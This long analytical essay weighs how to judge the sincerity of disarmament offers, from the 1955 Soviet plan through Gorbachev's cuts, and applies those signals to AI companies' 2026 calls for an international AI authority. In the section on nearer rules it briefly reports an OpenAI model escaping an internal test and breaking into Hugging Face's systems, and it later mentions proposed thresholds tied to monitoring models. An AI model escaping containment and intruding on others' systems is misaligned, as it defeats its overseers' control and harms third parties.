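The United States was already moving away from the positions the Soviet Union had just accepted. On 26 May Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told the National Security Council that the United States should stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower largely agreed that such a ban offered little safety, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). In September Stassen placed a formal reservation on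 earlier US positions. By the end of November the British Foreign Secretary, Harold Macmillan, was telling Parliament that the Soviet government had "never accepted control", according to the later debate in Hansard (1955).

In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) uses declassified American documents to explain why talks failed even though the sides were close on the main terms. He concludes that the US government did not favour an agreement. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock, in which at least one player would rather both sides keep arming than both disarm. In the more familiar Prisoners' Dilemma, both would rather disarm together, but each fears that the other will cheat. Better signals can reduce that fear, but they cannot produce an agreement that one government does not want.

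The case is therefore better evidence of how sincere the Western proposals were than of how sincere the Soviet ones were. Unusually, the Soviet Union accepted several of the Western terms, and the United States then backed away from them. Western governments could answer that they had offered those terms only as part of an agreement with effective control. In January 1956 Stassen still held that no agreement was better than one without real Soviet openness, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). He might have accepted a well-inspected agreement, though he wanted one that left the American nuclear arsenal in place.

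Soviet intentions are harder to establish. Khrushchev later wrote that he could not let inspectors travel around his country because they would have discovered how weak it was. This suggests he might have resisted the control that his own plan seemed to promise. It does not show he opposed disarmament, because a weak country has good reasons both to want fewer weapons and to hide how few it has. In his 1957 *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, Stassen acknowledged to the Soviet delegate that Moscow had been negotiating on equal force levels since 10 May 1955. But by then the Americans had already put aside the terms Moscow was holding to, so Moscow ran little risk of having to carry them out.

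The American counter-offer also complicates one of the signals from 1946, the push for a vote. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air, a plan later known as Open Skies. Khrushchev immediately told him it was "primarily a propaganda move", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Lodge (1955), in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, urged Stassen to "worry" the proposal "like a dog with a bone" until the General Assembly adopted it by an overwhelming vote. Baruch had also pushed for a vote, which looked like an attempt to shift blame. But Lodge wrote privately that he expected world opinion to pressure the Soviets into agreeing, so a government that seeks a vote against its rival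 may still want the rival to agree.

### Austria as a test of deeds

Five days after presenting their disarmament plan, the Soviets signed the Austrian State Treaty, which ended ten years of occupation by the four wartime allies. In April 1953, Eisenhower had named such a treaty as one of the deeds that could show the Soviets wanted peace. *The Nation* ran an article headlined "The 'Deed' We Wanted?" in April 1955, when agreement was near.

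As a signal, the Austrian State Treaty required much more of Moscow than a disarmament speech did. Soviet troops had to leave, and Moscow could not have sent them back without invading a neutral country. But Western troops had to leave too, and a neutral Austria separated two NATO members, West Germany and Italy, so a hostile Soviet government might have accepted the same bargain.

Larson's *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987) used the case to compare two theories of how enemies start to cooperate. In the first, tit-for-tat, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. The second was GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), which the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). The paper drew on the records of Eisenhower's administration, an aide's diary and the press of the time.

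Under Osgood's scheme, a government announces a small concession in advance and explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension. It invites the rival to reciprocate but does not make the concession conditional on this. It then carries out the concession on schedule and keeps making others for some time even if the rival does nothing. No concession may remove the government's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the government makes larger concessions, and if the rival takes advantage, it resists on that point and returns to smaller ones.

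Larson found that GRIT fitted the Austrian case better than tit-for-tat did. Tit-for-tat tends to get stuck at the start because a distrustful recipient can dismiss a single friendly act as a trick. A series of friendly acts is harder to dismiss. Laboratory work gives GRIT some support. In 1978 the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed experiments on conciliatory acts, many of them simple two-player games, and found that announcing a cooperative move and then making it tended to bring cooperation in return.

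The Austrian treaty changed American behaviour by helping to bring about the Geneva summit of July 1955, but the American position on disarmament hardened in the same months. Evangelista therefore doubts theories like GRIT, which treat the leaders' mistrust as the obstacle and neglect domestic pressure to keep arming. His objection is strong for the disarmament talks and weaker for Austria, where both sides wanted an agreement. The treaty was also good evidence only about Austria, since a government can be willing to give up an occupation zone and still refuse to let foreigners inspect its bomb factories.

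### The zero option

In 1979 NATO decided to base 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe, in response to Soviet missiles already aimed at the region. Large protests followed. On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles, which became known as the zero option.

Almost every visible signal suggested that the proposal was propaganda. Wittner explains in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Moscow would have given up 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy missiles that the Americans had not yet built. In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), an American diplomat recalls that people saw the proposal as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Its main champion, the Pentagon official Richard Perle, was well known for opposing earlier arms control. Reagan timed his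 speech for European audiences. On the evening of the speech, according to History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told a peace activist that the administration had taken the idea from her movement's banners.

The administration also turned down a chance to compromise. In July 1982, during a walk in the woods near Geneva, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a deal that would have left each side some missiles in Europe. Both governments rejected it. The American refusal to trade had been one of the better signs of insincerity in 1946, and by the same rule, an observer in 1982 would have grown more suspicious of the zero option. Reagan did propose an interim agreement on equal numbers of warheads in March 1983, but American missiles began arriving in Europe that autumn.

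In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since 1985, signed a treaty that went further than the zero option by including shorter-range missiles. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) reports that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846. In March 1987 the Americans had proposed inspections at "any time and place", and they were surprised when Moscow accepted. They then narrowed their own demand because their armed services and companies did not want Soviet inspectors to have that much access to American sites. An inspection demand can therefore work as a joker even if the officials who make it think they mean it.

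Officials still disagree about whether the offer was sincere in 1981. Wittner quotes one who said the aim was to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed", while Reagan, Perle and others denied that they had designed the proposal for refusal. West Germany's government had been pressing for something similar all year, so the idea had sincere supporters too. In a later interview with WGBH, Perle criticised Reagan for agreeing at the 1986 Reykjavik summit to leave some Soviet missiles in Asia. This criticism is consistent with Perle's denial, but someone hoping to make an agreement harder would also have objected to that concession.

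By the test of acceptance, the zero option was probably sincere from the start, whatever Perle wanted. If Moscow had agreed in 1981, Reagan would have found it very hard to deploy the missiles, because he needed to base them in countries where voters were marching against them. His public offer also limited what he could refuse later, much as the fame of Atoms for Peace had limited Eisenhower. According to *Milestones*, a State Department history, the administration was more inclined to consider the zero option when it came up again because the administration had proposed it first.

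The treaty does not settle the question. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* credits the American deployments with making Moscow give way. *Zero Option*, an encyclopedia entry, puts more weight on Gorbachev's unilateral concessions and adds that West European governments then balked because they feared Soviet superiority in conventional forces. On either account, the treaty is direct evidence of what Reagan's government was willing to do in 1987, but only indirect evidence about 1981, because the government's membership and its rival had both changed in those six years.

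### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, in March 1983. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons useless. Soviet leaders worried that a country with a working shield could attack without fearing retaliation, and Reagan answered that the United States would share the technology.

Reagan made the offer to Gorbachev in person at Geneva in November 1985 and again at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev did not believe him. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* reports Gorbachev's reply at Reykjavik: "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us." The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an earlier conversation in which Gorbachev explained his fears. He suspected that the Americans thought they were ahead in the relevant technologies and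 could gain military superiority, or even the ability to strike first, and he said the Soviet Union had to plan for the worst.

Reagan himself seems to have meant his offer. He kept repeating it in private, which is better evidence of personal belief than a speech because he had no public to impress. The offer also fitted his long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons. The evidence that his government would have carried it out is much weaker.

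American export controls denied the Soviet Union equipment far less sensitive than missile defences, and the administration did not ask Congress to change the law so that it could hand the defences over. These controls were an index, in Jervis's sense, and Gorbachev read them sensibly. The armed forces also had an obvious reason to object, since an enemy who knows how a defence works can look for ways to defeat it. The offer required nothing of the United States at the time, because the technology did not exist.

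The timetable made the promise even weaker. The last American proposal at Reykjavik, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), would have kept both countries in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, for ten years. Research and testing that the treaty permitted would have continued. If the United States had then deployed a shield in 1996, more than seven years after Reagan left office, a president who had not promised to share it would have had to do so, which is a simple form of the type shift problem.

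Later events fit Gorbachev's doubts without proving them. In June 1992 President George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, agreed to explore a joint system of protection against limited missile attacks. Bush lost the election that November, and the Clinton administration let the talks lapse. If a change of president could end talks on sharing after the Cold War, one would probably have ended Reagan's plan during it. Gorbachev was right not to rely on the offer, though he may have misjudged Reagan's sincerity.

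He could still have tested the offer by requesting a draft agreement on joint research or an immediate exception to the export controls. American officials would then have had to decide whether they supported their president. A refusal would have confirmed his suspicion at almost no risk to him.

### Gorbachev's unilateral steps

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. American officials replied that the Soviets had just finished an intensive series of tests and would lose little by pausing. The date also made the moratorium look like propaganda. A pause in testing is easy to reverse, and both countries had resumed testing after the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation, treats that earlier moratorium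 as a partial success that then failed.

Still, Gorbachev kept his moratorium for nearly nineteen months while the United States went on testing. In July 1986 he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, though no treaty required it. That September the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of military exercises on its territory as part of a European accord signed in Stockholm. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors since 1946, so these concessions were stronger evidence of sincerity than the moratorium.

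In January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, and US officials disagreed about how to interpret the offer. Edward Rowny, an adviser to Reagan on arms control, said in an oral history from the US Army Corps of Engineers that the Soviets were clearly making it "only for its effect on world opinion". Reagan's diary, which the National Security Archive quotes, shows that his advisers wanted to call the proposal a publicity stunt, but he preferred to endorse the aim and start discussing specifics. He reasoned that if it was a stunt, the Soviets would soon reveal that. Rowny and his colleagues then drafted a detailed reply to find out whether the Soviets were serious.

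Reagan's approach required him to give up little, did not depend on guessing correctly, and gave Gorbachev a reason to continue. After the Reykjavik summit failed, Gorbachev announced that his concessions still stood (*Los Angeles Times*, *Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says*, 1986). He again insisted that any agreement depend on limits to SDI, but dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles the following February.

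Gorbachev took the largest step on 7 December 1988, when he told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years and remove 10,000 tanks from Europe and the western Soviet Union. He asked for nothing in return. The cuts included six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, the kind of units that NATO expected to lead an attack.

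The first American response was polite, but the administration that took office in January was wary. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said on television that Gorbachev seemed interested in making trouble within the Western alliance. In May a White House spokesman called Gorbachev a "drugstore cowboy", a man who dresses as a cowboy but does not work as one. The sceptics had a serious argument that a country in economic trouble might cut its army to gain a breathing space, then compete again once it had recovered. Yoder argues more generally that constraints often push states with hostile aims to cooperate, so cooperation under pressure may reveal little about what they would do without that pressure.

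Evidence against the sceptics was already available in Moscow. *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman, 1989), a study for the US Air Force, describes a struggle among Soviet leaders over how far to cut the military budget and how unequal the cuts in Europe could be. Officers have little reason to fight a reduction they know is fake, yet in February 1988 a Soviet general, Ivan Tret'iak, used a Moscow newspaper to warn against weakening the country's defences.

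The withdrawals began in 1989, and Gorbachev did not use force when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell later that year. His 1988 offer was sincere. Yet the Soviet military moved large amounts of equipment east of the Urals shortly before a 1990 treaty would have limited it, and throughout these years the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that a 1972 treaty had banned. Anyone who inferred from the tank withdrawals that Moscow was honest about all armaments would have been badly wrong about biological weapons.

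### How recipients judge intentions

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge an adversary's intentions. She examined British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. For each case, she used archival documents and intelligence reports to see which kinds of evidence people cited for their conclusions, and whether those conclusions changed when the evidence did.

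She found that leaders relied on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meetings, and interpreted it in light of what they already believed. Intelligence services relied mostly on the adversary's military capabilities, which their analysts knew how to count. Neither group followed costly signals as consistently as signalling theory predicts. Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, changed their view of Soviet intentions after dealing with Gorbachev in person, while Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, did not.

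Three cases cannot establish a general law, and the reasons officials give in writing may differ from the ones that moved them. But the finding helps explain why the same Soviet acts looked sincere to some Americans and false to others. An intelligence service that counts tanks will notice a withdrawal only once the tanks have moved. A leader who trusts his impressions may notice a change in intentions sooner, but a charming liar can deceive him. Hitler deceived Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who came home from meeting him in September 1938 with the impression that he would keep his word.

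Mistrust can also survive good evidence. The political scientist Ole Holsti coded the public statements of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, and found that Dulles kept the same low opinion of the Soviet Union even when he saw its behaviour becoming less hostile, which he attributed to Soviet weakness. Because he could explain any concession this way, none could count as evidence of good intentions. Beliefs like his can produce the missed opportunities that Larson describes. An official can guard against this by writing down beforehand which acts would change his mind, as Eisenhower roughly did in 1953 when he asked for an Austrian treaty.

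### Counting the errors

The table compares six signals across the four cases. A false alarm means the signal suggested propaganda when the government would have carried out its offer. A miss means the signal suggested sincerity when the government would not have. The counts leave out the Soviet plan of 1955, because nobody knows whether Moscow would have carried it out. The zero option and Gorbachev's steps count as sincere, and the offer to share SDI counts as one the US government would not have honoured.

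| Signal | Soviet plan, 1955 | Zero option, 1981 | Sharing SDI, 1985–86 | Gorbachev's steps, 1985–88 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms the other side seems sure to refuse | Some, on bases and Germany | Yes (wrong) | No (wrong) | No (right) | 1 | 1 |
| Maker accepts the rival's terms or a compromise | Yes, on force levels and timing | No, rejected Nitze's deal (wrong) | Unclear | Yes, on inspection (right) | 1 | 0 |
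| Real sacrifice before any agreement | Left Austria, but under a separate treaty | No (wrong) | No (right) | Yes (right) | 1 | 0 |
| Laws, budgets and military plans fit the offer | Troop cuts from August 1955 | No, deployment went ahead (wrong) | No, export controls stayed (right) | Yes, generals objected to real cuts (right) | 1 | 0 |
| Staged for public opinion | Published the same evening | Yes (wrong) | Unclear, made in public and private | Yes (wrong) | 2 | 0 |
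| Maker keeps the offer open after a refusal | Yes, on force levels | Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (right) | 0 | 1 |

Staging was the least useful signal, since sincere governments also want public approval. Making sacrifices before an agreement and changing laws or plans to support the offer were better signals, each with no misses and one false alarm. Persistence never led to a false alarm, but it made Reagan's promise to share SDI look more reliable than it was.

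Five of the six false alarms come from the zero option, so the result depends heavily on how one judges that case. If Reagan's government would have backed out of the deal in 1981 and became sincere only later, those five signals were right at the time and the persistence of the offer becomes a miss. The totals would then change from six false alarms and two misses to one false alarm and three misses. The 1987 treaty makes the original offer look sincere in hindsight, which an observer in 1981 could not have taken into account.

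The sample is also tiny. The best signals were right in two cases out of three, and coin flips would do at least that well half the time. The cases are not independent, because three involve the same American president and two of those involve the same Soviet leader. Historians remember the zero option and Gorbachev's speech partly because they surprised people, so a list of famous cases probably contains too many sincere offers that looked false. People have forgotten many propaganda offers that looked false and were false, so the list omits cases in which the signals correctly indicated propaganda. CNA reduced this problem by choosing a failure, a partial success and a success, but it also had only three cases.

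Only one column of the table applies to a technology leader. In the SDI case, Gorbachev would have misjudged Reagan's offer if he had relied on its generous terms or on how often Reagan repeated them. He instead judged it by what the American government was already willing to sell him.

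## Do AI companies mean their calls for an IAEA for AI?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies, have all called for some form of international oversight of the most advanced systems. Unlike the United States in 1946, a company cannot sign a treaty and has to ask governments to create the body that would control it. As with the United States, governments can still ask whether a company would carry out its part if they said yes. OpenAI has made the most proposals, so most of the evidence concerns it, but that does not show that it is more or less sincere than the others.

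### What the companies asked for

The oldest and strongest of these proposals is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In it, chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This authority would cover every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed its models. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow.

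Altman returned to the IAEA comparison in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. In May, hours before President Trump met President Xi, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

More calls followed in June. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. A few days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) for an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch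 G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) describes how Altman then raised the idea of a forum at a lunch with heads of state at the G7 summit. That summer Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

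OpenAI's proposals changed a good deal over the three and a half years.

| Proposal | What the body could do | Who would control it | When it would start | What OpenAI would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Inspect, audit and restrict deployment above a threshold | An international authority | "Eventually", after voluntary and national steps | The final say over releasing its best models |
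| June 2026 | Coordinate the leading projects and slow them when needed | An international organization, not described further | "Ultimately" | Control of its own pace during a slowdown |
| July 2026 | Set standards, analyse risks, and supply the technology to those who follow the rules | A US-led forum of governments, experts and others | No date | Depends on enforcement, which Altman left open |
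| September 2026 | Agree on common measurements and incident reports | A US-led network of national institutes, with each country deciding what to make law | Soon, using institutes that already exist | Some secrecy about accidents and automated research |
| November 2026 | Nothing, since the proposal names no body; developers would agree on limits to capability | The developers | Before they cross the first threshold | Freedom to pass a threshold before showing adequate safeguards |

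Altman set out the July version in a Financial Times opinion piece, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises. The September version is OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI stressed these standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release.

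The proposed body therefore became weaker as the technology came closer. In 2023 Altman and his colleagues thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years, so a strict inspectorate would mostly have restricted work well in the future. Fortune (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own, so a strict inspectorate would by then have restricted work already under way.

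A company that only wanted credit for the idea would weaken it at about this point, but so might a company that wanted some agreement and hoped to get one by asking for less, since the American government opposed slowing down. Either way, the 2023 post is poor evidence of what OpenAI would accept today.

### Three suspicions that imply different things

Critics usually accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Because compliance is largely a fixed cost, an inspection that costs $40 million would take 0.1% of a company's $40 billion revenue but 20% of a start-up's $200 million revenue.

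Strict rules could be even harder on developers of open models, who publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer restrict its deployment or monitor what it does. A rule requiring developers to do either would favour OpenAI, which keeps its best models on its own servers.

OpenAI's 2023 post partly answers this charge by exempting companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. But a fixed threshold will cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model to a given level halves every year, a threshold that only a billion-dollar project can reach today will cover a $31 million project in five years. Whether the exemption protects small developers therefore depends on who may raise the threshold, which the post did not settle.

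The forum Altman proposed in July also has a commercial side. It would make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, and many of them would presumably buy it from American firms. The United States used reactor exports in much the same way after Atoms for Peace.

A company that wants an inspectorate because inspections would burden its rivals still wants the inspectorate, and would probably help to set it up. By the test of acceptance, its offer is sincere, although critics often cite this kind of regulatory capture as proof of bad faith. The proper complaint is that the terms are unfair, and the remedy is to change them, for instance by making the largest developers pay for everyone's inspections.

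A more serious suspicion is that companies call for an international body in order to delay regulation. The body would take years to negotiate, and in the meantime a company can tell legislators that the problem is global and that their own bill is premature. This motive would make the call insincere, since the company benefits only while the body does not exist. If the suspicion is right, the company will resist rules that could take effect soon, even as it praises rules that are years away.

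Some of OpenAI's statements fit that prediction uncomfortably well. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published on 3 June 2026, the company asked Congress to strengthen CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. A passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* specifies that CAISI's job should be "not to approve or block deployments". Five days after the blueprint came out, Altman and Pachocki called for a world organization able to slow all frontier AI development. So OpenAI wanted an international body to have, at some unstated date, more power over it than it would allow the US government now. One reasonable defence is that the blueprint dealt with current models and the proposed organization with much more dangerous ones, but that leaves open what would trigger the change.

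The remaining suspicion is that the companies make these calls for publicity. Semafor noted that OpenAI had joined Anthropic "both in filing for an IPO", a company's first sale of shares to the public, and in calling for a possible slowdown. Saying that a product may need its own IAEA is unlikely to reassure investors, though it does suggest that the product is powerful. The timing is weak evidence because OpenAI first made the request three years before it filed, and because staging for public opinion was the least reliable of the signals in the Cold War cases.

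A prospectus, the document that a company must give to investors, would be more informative than the date. American law punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company that expects an international body to slow its work has a reason to tell them. A line in the list of risks would be weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers list even remote risks there. Contracts for chips and data centres written so that the company could survive a year's halt would be stronger evidence.

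### Why a racing company might want a rule that binds everyone

Amodei and Hassabis both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not adopt it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a Prisoners' Dilemma.

Take two companies that score the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome for one company | A company that wants a binding rule | A company that does not |
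|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival slows | 4 | 4 |
| Both slow | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 3 |
| It slows and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of company race, because each scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows, the company gets 4 points by racing and fewer by slowing. If the rival races, it gets some points by racing and none by slowing. If a law forced a company and its rival to slow, the company would gain 2 points if it is the kind that wants a rule and lose 2 if it is the other kind. The second kind is therefore in Deadlock, as the American government was in 1955.

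Sincere and insincere companies both race, so racing is almost no evidence of whether a company is sincere. Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not, and that 95% of sincere companies and 99% of insincere ones would keep racing without a rule. Seeing the company race should lower the observer's probability that it is sincere only from 50% to 49%. People who cite a company's data-centre plans against its speeches on safety are mostly making the mistake of treating racing as a sign of insincerity.

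How a company lobbies on a proposed law that would bind both it and its rivals is much better evidence of its sincerity than whether it races to build AI. A sincere company should support such a law, which wouldn't put it at a disadvantage because its rivals would have to obey too. If 20% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would oppose the law, then a company's opposition should lower the estimated probability that it is sincere from 50% to 25%.

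An American company that sincerely wants international control of AI might still oppose a national law that forced it to stop while Chinese companies continued, since the law would not bind them. It has much less excuse for opposing a law that only requires testing and the reporting of accidents, because such a law would hardly slow it.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, answers the collective-action argument by saying that the companies chose to race. He is right that nobody forced them to. Altman and Pachocki list an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals, and a company that feared the race could have chosen other goals. But his reply is a stronger point about blame than about sincerity, because a person can choose to join a race and still sincerely want someone to stop it.

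Bengio's point bears on sincerity in one way, because companies can partly change the game they are in. Any of them could promise to stop at a stated level of capability if named rivals made the same promise and let outsiders check. A sincere company would risk little, since the promise would bind it only if the others joined. The companies have often said they would slow down if others did, but they have not offered terms a rival could sign. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, partly excuses them, but they could still publish the terms and ask for an exemption.

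Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools the companies lacked for a slowdown. The signatures do not commit the signers' employers, but they make it more awkward for a company to refuse if a government ever accepts, because the company would have to explain itself to staff it can't easily replace.

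### What the companies did about nearer rules

OpenAI's early record on binding rules is poor. In June 2023, a month after the superintelligence post, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, the company had argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 post, because OpenAI wanted strict control only of much more powerful systems. But it does show that the company was resisting actual legislation while proposing rules that did not yet exist.

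A California bill, SB 1047, offered a better test in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have applied to every company doing business in the state. OpenAI and Google opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that Congress should regulate such risks, not individual states. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

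California then passed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. According to Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill, and of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to go after critics. These are an opponent's allegations, but if accurate, they are stronger evidence of insincerity than a letter of opposition would be, because a company that merely preferred a federal law would have no need to intimidate critics.

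OpenAI has since shifted its position and now lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it supports. But in its June blueprint, it also wanted Congress to override "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". Many businesses prefer one national rule to fifty local ones for ordinary reasons. The worry is that the national rule will be weaker than the state laws it replaces, or that states will hold off on acting because they expect a national rule that never arrives.

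OpenAI gave some reassurance about this in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted, and asked for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among these requirements. Such gates go further than what OpenAI wanted in June, provided that somebody has the power to block deployment.

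This is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company asked for rules that would bind it soon, from a legislature that could pass them. A less ambitious request can be better evidence of sincerity if it is more likely to be granted. A world inspectorate that would cost a company $20 billion, but has a 1% chance of existing, has an expected cost of $200 million, while a national law that would cost it $1 billion, and has a 40% chance of passing, has an expected cost of $400 million. OpenAI's request would have been even stronger evidence before July, when one of its models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that, an insincere company might also have asked for regulation, to get a milder law than an angry Congress would write by itself.

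In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, though Google complained that the Act and the code might slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Signing therefore distinguishes the three companies from Meta but not from one another. It also required little of them, since the Act bound them anyway.

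Political spending is harder to interpret because some of it is personal. Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-signed both the 2023 and the November 2026 proposals. He is also a major donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against what it considers excessive AI regulation. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI says it supports. The money is Brockman's and not the company's, but he is one of the people who would decide whether OpenAI kept its word.

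In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift is fairly good evidence that Anthropic is not trying to delay regulation, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to make it. But this does not rebut the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking rules that burden its rivals would make the same gift.

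### Pauses, promises and a proposed speed limit

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, says the pause had a "real competitive cost" and uses this to argue for common standards.

A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because the company loses time it cannot recover, though only OpenAI knows how much it lost. The pause is also weaker evidence of support for international control than of concern about security. OpenAI's model had broken into another firm's systems two months earlier, so the company had good commercial and legal reasons to stop and repair its defences, whatever it thought of an IAEA for AI.

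The pause also slightly weakens the companies' main excuse, because OpenAI briefly slowed down alone and survived. That supports Bengio about short pauses, but it doesn't show that a company could stop for two years while its rivals continued, which is closer to what an international body might demand.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gave mixed evidence of its sincerity. In February it removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Four months later it asked for the world to have the option of a pause. A sincere company in a Prisoners' Dilemma might give up a promise that bound only itself while asking for one that bound everyone. An insincere company would also be glad to lose the promise. The removal is therefore mild evidence against Anthropic's sincerity about international control. It is strong evidence against relying on a company's unilateral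 promises. This one had looked like a case of tied hands, in the terms used earlier, but Anthropic had written it and could delete it without penalty.

In September Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company and examine its models, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If the evaluators arrive and stay, the companies will give up some secrecy every month, a continuing loss known in signaling theory as an installment cost. Until then the pledge is close to cheap talk, and its value as evidence of sincerity depends heavily on what the evaluators may see and publish. Anthropic's pledge is slightly stronger evidence than OpenAI's because Anthropic made it before knowing whether anyone would follow.

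In November, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on capability thresholds, and that a company show its safeguards are adequate before it crosses one. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether the developer could reliably monitor the model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

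Perplexity has an exact definition. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four options, and one that always gave it one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum permitted perplexity.

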